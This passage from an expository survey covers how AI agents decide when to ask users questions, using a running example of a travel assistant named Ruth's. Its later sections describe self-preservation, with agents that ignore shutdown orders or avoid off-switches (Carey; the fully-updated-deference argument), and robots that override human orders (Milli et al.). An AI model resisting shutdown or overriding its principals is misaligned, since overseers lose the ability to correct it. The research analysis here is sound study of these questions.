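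| Measure | Ask by value | Ask by uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| Questions | 8.24 | 10.33 |
| Repeats of the question just asked | 0 | 8.51 |
| Difference from the person's preferred speed | 7.9% | 14.7% |
| "Asked at the important decision points" (out of 7) | 5.32 | 4.00 |

The car that asked when it was uncertain mostly repeated itself, probably because the answers did little to reduce that uncertainty. A car that asks based on the value of an answer has no reason to repeat a question if another answer wouldn't change what it does. However, Myers and colleagues chose the threshold for asking to produce roughly the number of questions they wanted, so this threshold doesn't measure the burden on the driver either. Their calculation also underestimates the car's future performance by assuming it will ask no more questions, and overestimates it by assuming that uncertainty about later choices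 will resolve itself. They suggest that these errors may partly cancel out, but haven't proved it.

*Asking Smarter Questions* (2026) still chooses the question with the highest information gain, but it also models which features the person pays attention to when she answers.

### Starting from what other users want

Before the first question, the agent's confidence comes entirely from its prior. *Agentic-Priors* (2026) recommends estimating the prior from population data if relevant data exist. The user's past behaviour can also inform it. In the 2020 robot study, people first demonstrated what they wanted, and the researchers proved that collecting demonstrations before asking questions yields at least as much information as the reverse order. Ruth's assistant should likewise read her old bookings before it asks her anything.

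An agent can ask a new user fewer questions if it knows other users' preferences. Bose and colleagues tested this with simulated users who wanted answers to medical, mathematical and everyday questions in different styles. Their program learned from other users' complete profiles which preferences tend to go together, then asked each new user five questions and predicted the rest. If a user disliked a conversational tone, for example, it might next ask whether she wanted formal definitions. On a scale from 0, for answers written without any knowledge of the user's preferences, to 100, for answers written with the full profile, the program scored between 77 and 87. But assuming that everyone had average preferences, without asking anything, scored between 72 and 82. When the researchers removed the links between preferences, asking more questions raised the score above this baseline only very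 slowly.

These are averages, and they can hide poor results for unusual users. Suppose 95% of the assistant's other users prefer the aisle. The assistant starts at p = 0.95 for Ruth, which is above the break-even confidence of 0.9 for a single flight, so it books the aisle without asking. But if Ruth is one of the 5% who want the window, she loses 10 minutes, and the assistant never finds out unless she complains.

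In *When to Ask a Question*, Park, Donahue and Raghavan (2026) analyse this conflict between typical and unusual users. In their model, a user has n yes/no preferences and belongs to one of two groups with opposite tastes, such as budget and luxury travellers. Each of her preferences differs from her group's with a fixed probability. The system knows how common each group is but not which one she belongs to. She gains one point for each preference the system guesses correctly and nothing for those it asks about, so a question loses her about as much as a wrong guess.

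Suppose 90% of users belong to one group, everyone shares the tastes of their group, and there are six preferences to satisfy. If the system always guesses the majority's tastes, 90% of users get 6 points and the rest get 0, for an average of 5.4. Asking one question would reveal the user's group and give everyone 5 points. Guessing has the higher average, so the system should act without asking, even though the minority gets nothing. With 30 preferences, the system should ask, because asking averages 29 points and guessing averages 27. If individual tastes vary so much that the group predicts almost nothing, a question again isn't worth asking.

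Whether the system should ask also depends on how much its designer cares about inequality. Park and colleagues use a family of welfare measures that give increasing weight to users who do badly. One measure averages the square roots of users' points. In the example with six preferences, this average is 2.24 with the question and 2.20 without it, so asking is now better. As concern for inequality increases, the best number of questions in their model rises at first and then can fall back to zero. If anyone may deviate from her group, there is always some possible user for whom every guess is wrong. She gets 0 points however many questions the system asks, so a designer who cares only about the worst-off user gains nothing by asking.

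The researchers also used data from 5,000 people who had ranked ten kinds of sushi. The system had to work out which two each person liked best, and each question deducted 0.3 of the value of a correct guess. Asking helped the average user only from the third question onward, so a system that planned only one question ahead would have asked nothing. Four questions gave the best average result. With strong aversion to inequality, the best number was nine, and with even stronger aversion it was all ten. The best number didn't fall again in this test, because a person who answers all ten questions still ends up with 7 points.

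The model covers a single request and assumes that the system knows the population perfectly and that each question burdens every user equally. Reusing an answer across tasks reduces the conflict. If the same six preferences apply to two tasks, one question at the start gives everyone 5 points on the first task and 6 on the second, for a total of 11, compared with an average of 10.8 for never asking. Asking is then better even for a designer who cares only about the average.

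A strong prior can still slow learning about unusual users after the assistant has asked. If Ruth's answers are right 90% of the time, a single "window" lowers the assistant's confidence that she prefers the aisle only from 0.95 to 0.68, so it would still book an aisle seat. Her first answer should make it less sure of her preferences than it was before asking, so its query rate should fall more slowly for her than for a typical user.

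## What has been proved about how many questions an agent needs?

The query rates worked out so far are averages for invented users, but Ruth's errands might arrive in an order that keeps the assistant guessing wrong for months. A few theorems limit how bad this can get. Their bounds hold for every sequence of tasks that meets the theorem's assumptions, but aren't guaranteed for other sequences.

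### How often the user must correct the agent

The agent studied by Amin and colleagues never asks questions, and the user shows it the right plan only when the agent's plan is clearly worse. Suppose Ruth's flights have d features, such as price, travel time and legroom, and she gives each feature a hidden weight between −1 and 1. For any flight, the absolute values of its features add up to at most 1. A task can also add its own goals, which the assistant knows. The assistant books the best option according to its current estimate of her weights. Ruth shows it her own choice if that choice is better by more than a tolerance ε.

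However many tasks there are, and in whatever order they come, the number of corrections is at most

2d(d + 1) × ln(4√d/ε)

In the proof, each possible set of weights is a point in a space with d dimensions. The assistant draws an ellipsoid, a stretched ball, around all these points and uses its centre as the estimate. When Ruth corrects a booking, her true weights must favour her choice over the assistant's more strongly than the centre did. Her weights therefore lie on one side of a plane through the centre, and the assistant can discard everything on the other side. It then draws the smallest ellipsoid that contains the remaining half and moves its estimate to the new centre. With two features, each correction shrinks the ellipsoid by at least 15%. But the assistant never discards weights within ε/2 of the true ones, because they lie on the same side of the plane. The ellipsoid therefore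 can't shrink below a certain size, so the number of corrections must be finite.

With ε = 0.1, the bound is 48 corrections for two features, 101 for three and 269 for five. It is therefore useful for Ruth's 60 errands only if she cares about just one or two features. But the bound doesn't depend on T, so over 10,000 errands with five features, Ruth would correct fewer than 3% of the bookings.

Amin and colleagues also prove that, in the worst case, every method makes at least a number of mistakes proportional to d × log(1/ε). Suppose the assistant knows only that Ruth would pay between €0 and €160 extra for a direct flight. An adversary picks an errand where the direct flight costs €80 more, so the assistant has an even chance of choosing wrongly. Ruth's choice halves the range, and the adversary sets the next price difference at the middle of what remains. After four such errands, the range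 is €10 wide and the assistant has been wrong twice on average. If Ruth has d separate preferences like this, the adversary can do the same for each. A gap remains between this lower bound, which grows with d, and the upper bound, which grows roughly with d².

If the agent can choose the tasks, it needs only about log(1/ε) demonstrations, however many preferences the user has. Each demonstration shows what she would do in every situation, so one well-designed task can test all her preferences at once. Four would be enough to learn every weight to within 0.1. But this counts each demonstration as one, regardless of its length. A made-up trip with a carefully priced alternative for each of 50 preferences would take Ruth far longer than a question about seats.

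The main bound has a similar weakness because it assumes that each correction reveals the user's complete behaviour in a task. If she shows only a single run, luck can affect the outcome, so the agent has to average over many corrections. The bound then grows by a factor of roughly 1/ε², which is 100 for ε = 0.1.

Needing few corrections also doesn't mean that the agent understands the user. If Ruth requests the same errand every week, the assistant can keep applying her first correction without learning anything about what she would want on a different trip.

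### What keeps the number of questions low

An agent that can ask questions can learn before it makes a mistake. In *Selective Sampling and Imitation Learning via Online Regression*, Sekhari, Sridharan and colleagues (2023) study a learner that makes a choice in each task and then decides whether to ask an expert what she would have chosen. The expert can give different answers in identical situations. The learner has a set of models that predict how likely each answer is, and it assumes that one of the models is correct.

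The assistant asks only if another model that fits the earlier answers about as well as its current one could change its choice. Suppose its current model predicts that Ruth wants a quiet restaurant 70% of the time. If the other plausible models put this between 55% and 85%, a quiet restaurant is the better choice under all of them, so the assistant doesn't ask. If they range from 45% to 95%, it asks, because a quiet restaurant is the worse choice under the models below 50%.

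The theorem limits the number of questions by adding two amounts. One is the number of tasks in which the expert herself is nearly undecided, and the other is the number of questions needed to rule out wrong models. Let the margin of a task be the gap between the probabilities of her two most likely answers, and let T_m be the number of tasks with a margin of m or less. Leaving out constants and logarithms,

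regret ≤ m × T_m + R/m

questions ≤ T_m + R × E/m²

R is the error that a standard prediction method accumulates while learning. For a finite list of models, R is at most about the logarithm of the list's length. E is the eluder dimension, which measures how many situations in a row can still surprise a learner that has seen all the earlier ones. Both bounds hold for every m, and the learner doesn't have to choose a value for m.

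If Ruth is never nearly undecided, T_m is zero for some m, and neither bound grows with the number of tasks, apart from logarithms. But the second part of the question bound is 100 times larger if her closest choices are 52 to 48 (m = 0.04) than if they are 70 to 30 (m = 0.4). The agent needs many answers to rule out wrong models when her answers are almost random, although a wrong choice in such a task does little harm.

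Between these extremes, suppose tasks come from a fixed distribution and the share with a margin below m is proportional to m. Questions then grow at most like T^(2/3) and regret like T^(1/3), so eight times as many tasks lead to about four times as many questions, and the query rate halves. *Interactive Machine Learning* (Zhu, 2023) also lets the learner decline uncertain decisions for a controlled penalty. The learner then needs exponentially fewer answers, even without assuming that near-ties are rare.

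The eluder dimension matters because some answers help in many situations and others in only one. If Ruth judges hotels by a fixed weighting of a few features, her answer about a hotel in Porto also helps with one in Vienna, and E is roughly the number of features. But suppose she has 100 kinds of errand and follows one simple rule for all of them, except perhaps one. Asking about airport transfers won't reveal an exception about train tickets, so the assistant has to ask about nearly every kind. Sekhari and colleagues prove that no learner can avoid this in general. For some sets of preferences, any learner that asks fewer than √T questions has a regret of at least √T in some case. Over 10,000 tasks, that means at least 100 questions or a regret of at least 100.

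Regret in this theorem is how much worse the learner does than a policy that knows Ruth's probabilities and always picks the likelier option. This differs from the meaning of regret for her dinners. If she wants a quiet restaurant 70% of the time, an assistant that always books one has no regret by the theorem's measure, although it disappoints her on three evenings in ten. Asking her could prevent that, but in Sekhari and colleagues' set-up the learner gets the answer after it has chosen, so the answer can help only with later tasks.

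The paper extends the method to tasks with several steps. If the expert's actions vary, an agent that only watches may need exponentially more demonstrations as the number of steps grows. An agent avoids this if it can ask the expert what to do in the situations it reaches. In a standard test, balancing a pole on a cart, the method performed as well as programs that asked all the time, and it asked far fewer questions.

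### Asking whenever plausible models disagree

Both approaches let the agent make mistakes while it learns. Cohen and colleagues aim for an agent that almost never does something its human wouldn't do, even at the start and in a world that never resets. Their agent takes each action with the lowest probability that any plausible model gives it, and asks with the remaining probability. A model counts as plausible if its weight is at least a fraction α of the combined weight of all models that are at least as likely.

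If q_t is the probability of asking at task t, the expected sum of q_t³ over all tasks, for ever, is at most

A × (24/w + 12)/α³

where A is the number of possible actions and w is the weight the agent gives the true model at the start. Since the sum is finite, the probability of asking must go to zero. But a cubed probability is tiny once the probability is small, so the agent may never stop completely. If q_t were 1/√t, the sum of the cubes would be finite, yet the agent would ask about 200 times in the first 10,000 tasks and would keep asking occasionally for ever. The most the theorem permits is growth in proportion to T^(2/3).

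The bound is also enormous. The travel agency example has 531,441 models and 17 actions, and α is 10⁻¹⁴. If every model starts with the same weight, the bound is about 2 × 10⁵⁰, so the program could ask at every one of its 32,768 steps without exceeding it. In the experiment it asked only about 487 times. The theorem guarantees that the questions eventually become rare, but only the experiment indicates how soon, and only for one simple case. Cohen and colleagues call the bound's dependence on the size of the problem disappointing and don't know whether it can be improved.

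The chance that the agent ever drops the true model from its plausible set is at most α/w, or about five in a billion in the travel agency. Making α ten times smaller makes this limit ten times smaller, but it also makes the bound on asking a thousand times larger.

As long as the true model stays in the set, the agent never takes an action that the human would never take, because that model gives the action a probability of zero. The paper also proves that events that would be very unlikely with the human in charge remain unlikely with the agent in charge. This second guarantee is much weaker in practice. With the travel agency's numbers, it would limit the risk of a disaster only if the disaster's probability with the human in charge had more than 10¹⁹ zeros after the decimal point.

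### When a mistake can't be undone

An average score over many tasks can hide one catastrophic mistake. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) gives each action a probability of avoiding catastrophe, meaning irreparable harm. The agent's score is the product of these probabilities, which is its chance of getting through all the tasks safely. The agent can ask a mentor what she would do, but it never observes these probabilities, because in practice people see only whether a catastrophe happened. Regret is the mentor's chance of getting through safely minus the agent's.

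Their first theorem shows that if the share of tasks on which the agent asks approaches zero as the number of tasks grows, then in the worst case its regret approaches 1. This means the agent is almost certain to cause a catastrophe where the mentor would have been safe. The proof divides all possible situations into many sections, each with its own safe action, so an answer in one section doesn't help in any other. The number of sections grows faster than the number of questions but more slowly than the number of tasks, so the agent has to guess in most sections and returns to each of them many times.

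For example, take a million tasks, 1,000 questions and 10,000 sections. The agent has no answer for at least 9,000 sections and guesses wrong in about half of them. Suppose each wrong action has at most a 1 in 20,000 chance of causing a catastrophe, and a 1 in 40,000 chance on average. The agent acts wrongly about 450,000 times, so its chance of avoiding catastrophe is about e^(−11.25), or 1 in 77,000. The tasks can arrive at random instead of being chosen by an adversary, and the agent can even know them in advance. It still fails, because the mentor's rule has no pattern it could learn.

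The second theorem excludes such rules with two assumptions. The first is that the mentor's rule belongs to a known class that an agent could learn if mistakes did no lasting harm. One standard test is that the class has a finite VC dimension and the tasks do not concentrate too heavily on a few exact situations. The VC dimension is the largest number of situations for which the rules in the class can produce every possible combination of actions. If the Littlestone dimension, a stricter measure, is finite, the tasks can come in any order. The second assumption is that similar situations call for similar actions. If the mentor's action was right in one situation, taking it in a nearby one adds a risk of at most L times the distance between them.

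The agent gives each candidate rule a weight, and at random times it asks the mentor what to do and uses the answer to update the weights. In each task it picks a rule with probability proportional to its weight. It takes the action that rule recommends if the mentor has already chosen that action in a similar enough situation, and otherwise it asks. The weights keep mistakes rare, and the similarity check ensures that any mistake does little harm.

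Let T be the number of tasks and n the number of measurements that describe a situation. Up to constants and logarithms, regret falls like T^(−1/(2n+1)), while the number of questions grows like T^((4n+1)/(4n+2)). With one measurement, L = 1 and a million tasks, the agent would make about 100 mistakes. Each would add a risk of at most 1 in 10,000, for a total of at most about 1%. The agent would ask about 100,000 questions, or one for every ten tasks.

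In this model the agent only has to stay safe. Most agents also have to get something done, and their earlier actions affect the state of the world. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the difficulty with two unfamiliar actions, one leading to high rewards forever and the other to low rewards forever. Without help, an agent can neither ignore these actions nor safely try them.

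Many earlier guarantees avoid this problem by comparing the agent with a better policy only in the situations the agent reaches. By that standard, if Ruth's assistant insults her largest client and she loses the account, the assistant has no further regret if it handles her remaining errands well. The 2025 paper instead starts the mentor and the agent from the same point, lets each act separately, and compares their total rewards. The agent still follows a learned rule in familiar situations and asks in unfamiliar ones. The proof shows that its total loss of reward is at most about T times its regret in the safety problem. Since that regret falls like T^(−1/(2n+2)), the loss of reward grows like T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)), more slowly than the number of tasks. The number of questions grows at the same rate as the loss.

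Both query rates approach zero, but very slowly if a situation takes many measurements to describe. The table shows the factor by which the number of tasks must grow to halve the bound on the agent's query rate, ignoring logarithms.

| Measurements per situation (n) | 2024 bound | 2025 bound |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 64 | 16 |
| 2 | 1,024 | 64 |
| 5 | 4.2 million | 4,096 |
| 10 | 4.4 trillion | 4.2 million |

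Describing a business trip well would take more than ten measurements. In the 2025 paper, Plaut and colleagues call their bounds "only barely sublinear" when n, the number of measurements, is large, and they consider the algorithm not ready for practical use. The algorithm also needs a perfect measure of how similar two situations are. They expect that starting with a set of recorded examples could greatly reduce the number of questions, because the agent now has to cover the whole space of situations by asking. For Ruth's assistant, those examples could be her old bookings.

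### What carries over to a real user

The negative results carry over to real users more easily than the positive ones. A user who changes her mind or taps the wrong button only makes learning harder, so the lower bounds still hold when users are less reliable than the theorems assume. But these bounds describe worst cases. Nobody sets Ruth's flight prices to fall exactly where her assistant is least certain, and her tastes probably have more of a pattern than the sections in the catastrophe proof.

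None of the bounds includes c or s. The theorems bound questions and regret separately, and according to the 2025 paper, it is unclear how to weigh one against the other. An agent can therefore still ask far too many questions even if its query rate falls to zero. When questions grow like T^(2/3) and regret like T^(1/3), going from 1,000 tasks to a million multiplies the bound on questions by 100 and the bound on regret by 10. If both bounds are accurate, questions eventually burden the user more than mistakes do, whatever the values of c and s.

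All five guarantees assume that the truth is among the agent's hypotheses. This assumption fails if Ruth wants quiet restaurants except with clients who are old friends, and the assistant doesn't record who is a friend. A larger set of hypotheses makes such a failure less likely, but the number of extra questions depends on the method. In Sekhari and colleagues' bound, squaring the number of models only doubles R, though E may rise too. In Cohen and colleagues' bound, α has to shrink along with w, so ten times as many equally likely models make the bound about 10,000 times larger.

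The theorems also assume that the user's preferences or habits stay the same. If Ruth has five preferences and each changes with probability h = 0.02 per task, the chance that all five stay the same for 60 tasks is 0.98³⁰⁰, or about 0.2%. At h = 0.001 it is 74%. After a change, her new weights may lie in a region that the ellipsoid method has already discarded, and a bound that assumes the true weights are never discarded then no longer applies.

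Reliable answers matter most for that method, because one mistaken correction can make it throw away the half that contains Ruth's true weights. If one correction in ten is mistaken, the chance of ten sound ones in a row is 35%. The method also needs Ruth to examine every plan. Amin and colleagues say a flaw she doesn't notice arguably shouldn't count as a mistake, but she still loses money if the assistant books an overpriced hotel and she never looks at the alternatives.

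Sekhari and colleagues allow for unreliable answers, but they define the right choice as the one the expert is most likely to give. In Anthropic's experiment, most testers approved a clearly dangerous command. An agent that learned from them would conclude that it should run the command. It would have no regret as the theorem defines it, and it could stop asking.

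## What happens when the agent misjudges when to stop asking?

Even if Ruth answers every question carefully, her assistant can stop asking at the wrong time because it misjudges how often its guesses are wrong. In the dinner example, after n answers in a row in favour of a quiet restaurant, the true chance that the next booking is wrong is 1/(n + 2). With c = 1 minute and s = 10 minutes, the assistant should stop asking after eight answers. Suppose its estimate of that chance is off by a constant factor.

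### What each mistake loses

If the assistant estimates its chance of being wrong at half the true figure, it stops asking after three answers. It then believes it will be wrong at one dinner in ten, but it will actually be wrong at one in five. From then on it loses an average of 0.2 × 10 = 2 minutes per dinner, when a question would have taken 1. Over the next 97 dinners it loses 97 minutes, or 9.7s, more than an assistant that asks every time.

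If the assistant uses double the true figure, it asks 18 times. The ten surplus questions take 10 minutes and prevent mistakes worth about 7.2 minutes, so Ruth loses only 2.8 minutes, or 0.28s. The table adds some larger errors. Its first two rows compare the assistant with one that asks every time, and the other rows compare it with one that stops after eight questions, assuming that Ruth's answers keep agreeing.

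| Assistant's estimate of its error | Questions | True error when it stops | Minutes lost over 100 dinners |
|---|---|---|---|
| One third of the truth | 2 | 25% | 147 |
| Half the truth | 3 | 20% | 97 |
| Correct | 8 | 10% | 0 |
| Double the truth | 18 | 5% | 2.8 |
| Triple the truth | 28 | 3.3% | 8.7 |
| Correct, but never below 12% | 100 | Never stops | 68 |

An agent that underestimates its error by a factor of k stops asking when its true expected loss is about k × c. It then loses about (k − 1) × c at every later task, whatever the stakes. An agent that overestimates its error by a constant factor stops later, after a finite number of extra questions. The assistant in the last row always expects a question to save at least 1.2 minutes, so it never stops asking, and its losses also grow with the number of dinners. But over-asking loses at most c per task, while a wrong action can lose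 s.

These figures are averages over everyone who might have given the same three answers. About a third of those people want a quiet restaurant at more than 90% of their dinners, and stopping after three questions does them no harm. One in 16 would prefer a lively restaurant at most dinners, and the assistant gets more of their dinners wrong than right.

The model also leaves out what the assistant learns from an answer and can use at later dinners. With 60 dinners ahead and no corrections, the assistant should ask at least 15 times, so at least seven of the ten "surplus" questions were worth asking. Stopping after three questions would look even worse compared with the best policy, which does better than asking every time.

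### Why only one of the mistakes tends to correct itself

An agent that asks too much keeps getting answers that test its estimates. The assistant that never puts its chance of error below 12% expects to mispredict at least 12% of Ruth's answers. If that estimate is right, the chance of it predicting 50 answers in a row correctly is at most about 1 in 600, so if this happens, it has good reason to lower its estimate. The assistant that stopped asking after three gets no more answers to check its estimate against.

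Learning theorists call this problem apple tasting, because an inspector finds out whether an apple is good only by tasting it. In *Apple Tasting*, Raman, Subedi and colleagues (2023) studied a learner that answers yes or no at each step and sees the truth only after a yes. They assumed that one of the learner's candidate rules is always right. If the learner saw the truth every time, its expected number of mistakes would either stay below a fixed limit or, if the candidate rules were too varied, grow in proportion to the number of steps, T. When it sees the truth only after a yes, the number can also grow in proportion to √T. So on some problems, a learner that would make only a limited number of mistakes with full feedback keeps making new ones. Ruth's assistant is in the same position if "yes" means "I should ask here", because it finds out whether a question was needed only by asking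 it.

The usual remedy is for the agent to ask occasionally even when it sees no need. *Learning the Truth From Only One Side of the Story* (2020) traces this to the first paper on apple tasting, which randomly changed some of the learner's "no" answers to "yes", less often over time. *Active Imitation Learning with Noisy Guidance* (2020) does the same for a learner that decides whether to consult an expert or rely on a rule of thumb. The researchers had to check at random more often when some actions were much more common than others. Suppose Ruth's assistant has stopped asking routinely but still asks at ten random dinners. If she wants a lively restaurant one time in five, the assistant has an 89% chance of hearing so at least once. If she wants one only one time in 20, the ten checks lose her about 5 minutes.

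Without such checks, the assistant has only her silence, which it can easily mistake for approval. Suppose it stops asking after three answers and then records every dinner without a complaint as another vote for quiet restaurants. After 97 such dinners, it has 100 "votes" and puts its chance of error at 1/102, although the true figure is still 1/5. Correcting its original mistake, the halved estimate, would have made it start asking again when it had only three answers on record, but it would not do so with 100 votes recorded.

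Some learning methods are designed to treat silence as approval. According to *MILE* (2025), two earlier methods for training robots, IWR and Sirius, treat the robot's own actions as correct examples whenever the supervisor doesn't step in. MILE instead estimates how likely a person is to intervene in each situation, and uses that estimate to judge how much a lack of intervention reveals. This depends on the person and on what she expects. *Recent Advances in Leveraging Human Guidance for Sequential Decision-Making Tasks* (2021) describes an experiment in which some trainers were told that the agent would take their silence as praise, and others that it would take it as criticism. The agent performed well only if it adjusted its interpretation of silence to match.

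Even spoken feedback depends on expectations. *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (2017) had people train a virtual dog whose behaviour in the last round was middling. People who had earlier seen the dog behave badly gave this middling behaviour slightly positive feedback on average (9.8), while those who had already seen middling behaviour gave it negative feedback (−18.3). The paper also notes that trainers tend to comment less as training goes on, possibly because they get tired. If Ruth's last assistant was bad, she may accept many noisy restaurants before she complains, and she'll probably say less each month.

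An agent that learns from complaints can also misjudge what its user wants. *The Geometry of Learning to Avoid Interventions* (2026) points out that many different policies can avoid interventions equally well, so avoiding them doesn't identify the one the user wants. A method that only tried to avoid interventions did well when they were informative and got worse as they became less so. An assistant that has learned to book places Ruth doesn't complain about may have learned what she will tolerate without learning what she prefers.

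### When asking too much is the worse mistake

All this favours asking too much over asking too little, but only as long as Ruth keeps using the assistant and answering properly. Suppose she would lose 15 hours over the rest of the year if she gave up on the assistant. The assistant that asks 18 times saves her about 94 minutes compared with the one that stops after three. But if each of the 15 extra questions carries a 1% chance that she gives up in annoyance, she loses 126 minutes on average, so she is better off with the assistant that stops too early.

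Careless answers have a similar effect. Suppose Ruth answers three questions properly, then taps "quiet" without looking. The assistant that asks 18 times treats the last 15 taps as evidence and stops with its true error still at 20%. It makes the same mistakes as the assistant that stopped after three, and it has taken 15 more minutes of her time. Its records are also worse, because they contain 15 careless answers that look real.

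Evidence that people behave this way comes mostly from requests for permission. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports of trouble with agents that handle files. In 80 of them, the user had switched on automatic approval, which some people do to avoid hundreds of prompts per session. In 31, the prompt didn't show what the command would do to the files. The paper concludes that too many uninformative prompts drive people to allow everything. Because it analysed only reports of trouble, it doesn't show how common the habit is among users in general. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (2026) identifies the same risk in the commercial agents it reviewed. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, warns that repeated approval may reflect habit, fatigue or a deadline rather than growing trust.

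An agent that asks less as its user approves more can go from asking too much to asking too little. If it asks so often that the user stops reading and approves everything automatically, it takes those approvals as a reason to stop asking. For frequent, low-stakes decisions, it is probably safer to stop asking a little early and check occasionally. For rare, high-stakes decisions, it is safer to keep asking, because there are too few questions to wear the user out.

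### When the model leaves out what the user cares about

An assistant that is wrong by a factor of two can correct itself with enough honest answers, but more answers may not help if its model of Ruth leaves out what she cares about. Suppose the assistant knows only the prices of three restaurants, €30, €50 and €70, and Ruth orders a table at the €50 one because it is quiet. The €30 one should be best for her if she likes to save money, and the €70 one if she likes expensive places. No preference about price makes the €50 one best, so the assistant can explain her order only as a mistake, and may book another restaurant that it expects to suit her better.

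Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017), in *Should Robots be Obedient?*, studied when a robot should follow such orders. In their model, a human gives the robot an order in each round, and the robot decides whether to carry it out. The value of an action depends on its features and on weights that only the human knows. She usually orders something good but sometimes makes mistakes. The robot estimates her weights from all her orders so far and takes the action that is best according to its estimate. The researchers measured the robot's obedience (how often it does what she ordered) and its autonomy advantage (how much more value it achieves than a robot that always obeys).

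If the robot's model is right, it does at least as well on average as a robot that always obeys, and strictly better unless the human never errs. After many orders, it knows the human's preference weights so well that it follows an order only when that order is the best one. The robot eventually gains more by overriding people who make more mistakes, but this takes longer because their orders are poorer evidence of what they want.

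Milli and colleagues then gave the robot a wrong model. In their simulations, it chose among ten actions, each normally described by ten features. When the robot's model lacked some of the features the human cared about, it obeyed less than it should have, and she could end up worse off than with a robot that always obeyed. When the model had extra features that didn't matter to her, the robot obeyed more than necessary, because it could explain more of her orders, but it still learned to do as well as possible. Ruth's assistant would have done better with a list that included noise, the colour of the chairs and the age of the building, even though only one of them matters.

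How the robot forms its estimate also matters. A Bayesian robot, which combines the orders with its prior, performs best when all its assumptions are correct. A simpler robot ignores the prior and uses the weights that make the orders most likely. It is at least as likely as any other robot of this type to follow the first order. Misjudging how error-prone the human is can change the Bayesian robot's choices but not the simpler robot's. This is a reason to give up a little performance for a method that depends less on the designer's assumptions.

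The simpler robot can also detect when its model is wrong. If a single order is its only evidence, it should almost always agree with that order, since some set of weights nearly always makes the order the best choice. For the first ten rounds, the robot obeys and counts how often it agrees with each order judged on its own. If the count is too low, its model probably lacks something, and it keeps obeying from then on. This robot did better than one without the test when its model was missing features, and just as well when the model was complete.

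In this setup, the human gives her order whether or not the robot asks for it. A wrong model of the user does more harm when the agent has to ask. If the assistant would dismiss a request for the €50 restaurant as a slip, the user's answer can't change the booking. Under the single-task rule, the assistant therefore doesn't ask, and it never gets the evidence that would have shown its model was wrong.

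### Mistakes that the agent can't detect

Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, showed that an agent with a faulty model may ignore even an order to shut down. In CIRL, or cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, a human and a machine share a goal that only the human knows. The robots of Milli and colleagues are based on the same framework. In Carey's game, the machine chooses between a safe action worth 1 and a risky action that is equally likely to be worth 2 or −50. The human knows which. In nine games out of ten, the machine has the right formula for these values. In the tenth, a sign error in the formula makes it believe the risky action is worth 2 or 54.

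The faulty machine takes the risky action whatever the human orders, since even a payoff of 2 exceeds the 1 for the safe action. This loses 50 points in 5% of games, which lowers the average by 2.5. No other outcome is worth more than 2, so the human loses on average however she plays. A shutdown button that the machine can ignore changes nothing, because the machine calculates no benefit from shutting down. If the designers instead force it to obey the button, she can order the safe action and then shutdown. A working machine then earns 1 and a faulty one earns 0, for an average of 0.9.

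The forced button fails again if the machine can avoid the situation in which the button works. Carey tried rewarding the machine for shutting down, but then machines that were working properly shut down too. He also tried giving it a reward exactly equal to what it expected to lose by shutting down. That worked when avoiding the button left the machine slightly worse off, but failed when avoiding it left the machine slightly better off, for example because it could use the button's parts for something else.

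Earlier theorems, which suggested that a machine does no harm by departing from its orders, assume that it draws the correct conclusions from what it sees. A machine with a sign error doesn't. Carey also found a fault that the test of Milli and colleagues can't detect. Suppose a restaurant has a quiet dining room and a loud bar, and Ruth's assistant records both as "table at the restaurant". Ruth always asks for the dining room. The assistant predicts her orders perfectly, so it passes the test and starts booking by itself, but it puts her clients in the bar every time.

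Carey built these games to show that such failures are possible, so they don't show how likely the failures are. He proposes a small, separate piece of code that carries out a shutdown order whatever the rest of the system has concluded, and that designers can check separately. For Ruth, this would be a "stop" command that doesn't pass through the assistant's model of her preferences. *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) describes the disagreement as one over whether a machine's freedom to override its user is a feature, as Milli and colleagues argued, or a bug. It can be either, depending on whether the agent's model of its user's preferences is right, which the agent isn't well placed to judge.

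### When the agent has learned all it can

A related argument, called the problem of fully updated deference, applies even if the agent learns exactly as its designers intended. It is a reply to *The Off-Switch Game* (2016), which showed that an agent unsure of what its user wants has a reason to let her switch it off. Suppose Ruth's assistant could rearrange her Friday and thinks the change is equally likely to save or waste 10 minutes. Making the change without asking is worth nothing on average, while proposing it is worth 5 minutes, because she will veto it if it would waste her time. Once the assistant is sure the change would save her 10 minutes, her veto adds nothing, and even a small c makes it better to act without asking.

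Whether the agent asks also depends on how much it trusts the user's judgement. *On Corrigibility and Alignment in Multi Agent Games* (2025) found in simple games that the less rational the agent believes the human to be, the more uncertain it must be before it asks her. The relation was roughly linear.

Critics at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), including Eliezer Yudkowsky, object that an uncertain agent has a better option than letting itself be switched off. It can keep running, learn everything it can about what people want, and then act on its final estimate. By then, nothing the user says would change that estimate, so the agent has no reason to consult her. Because it can foresee this, it has a reason to resist being switched off now. *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) illustrates this with a machine that believes people want blue paperclips,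 red paperclips or yellow staples. When it starts making blue paperclips, people try to switch it off. It asks for their favourite colour, is told "red", and fills the universe with red paperclips, because what people actually want was never among the possibilities it considered.

Uncertainty alone doesn't keep an agent cautious. *Utility uncertainty vs expected information gain*, an online discussion, points out that an agent which expects no further evidence acts on the average of its beliefs, however uncertain it is. If Ruth's assistant is 60% sure she wants an aisle seat and doesn't expect any answer to change that, it will book the aisle as readily as if it were certain.

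Stuart Russell, who co-wrote the off-switch and obedience papers, replied that the paperclip machine is certain of something false, which can happen only if its designers gave the truth a probability of zero. Suppose the assistant is 99% sure that Ruth wants a quiet restaurant 95% of the time, and leaves a 1% chance that her choice depends on something it doesn't record, which would make either answer equally likely. Each time she answers "lively", the odds of the second explanation multiply by ten, so three such answers in a row raise its probability from 1% to 91%. If that probability had started at zero, no number of answers would have raised it. Russell added that an agent whose final estimate is only slightly wrong, giving people 99.9% of what they could have had, would still serve them far better than they could serve themselves.

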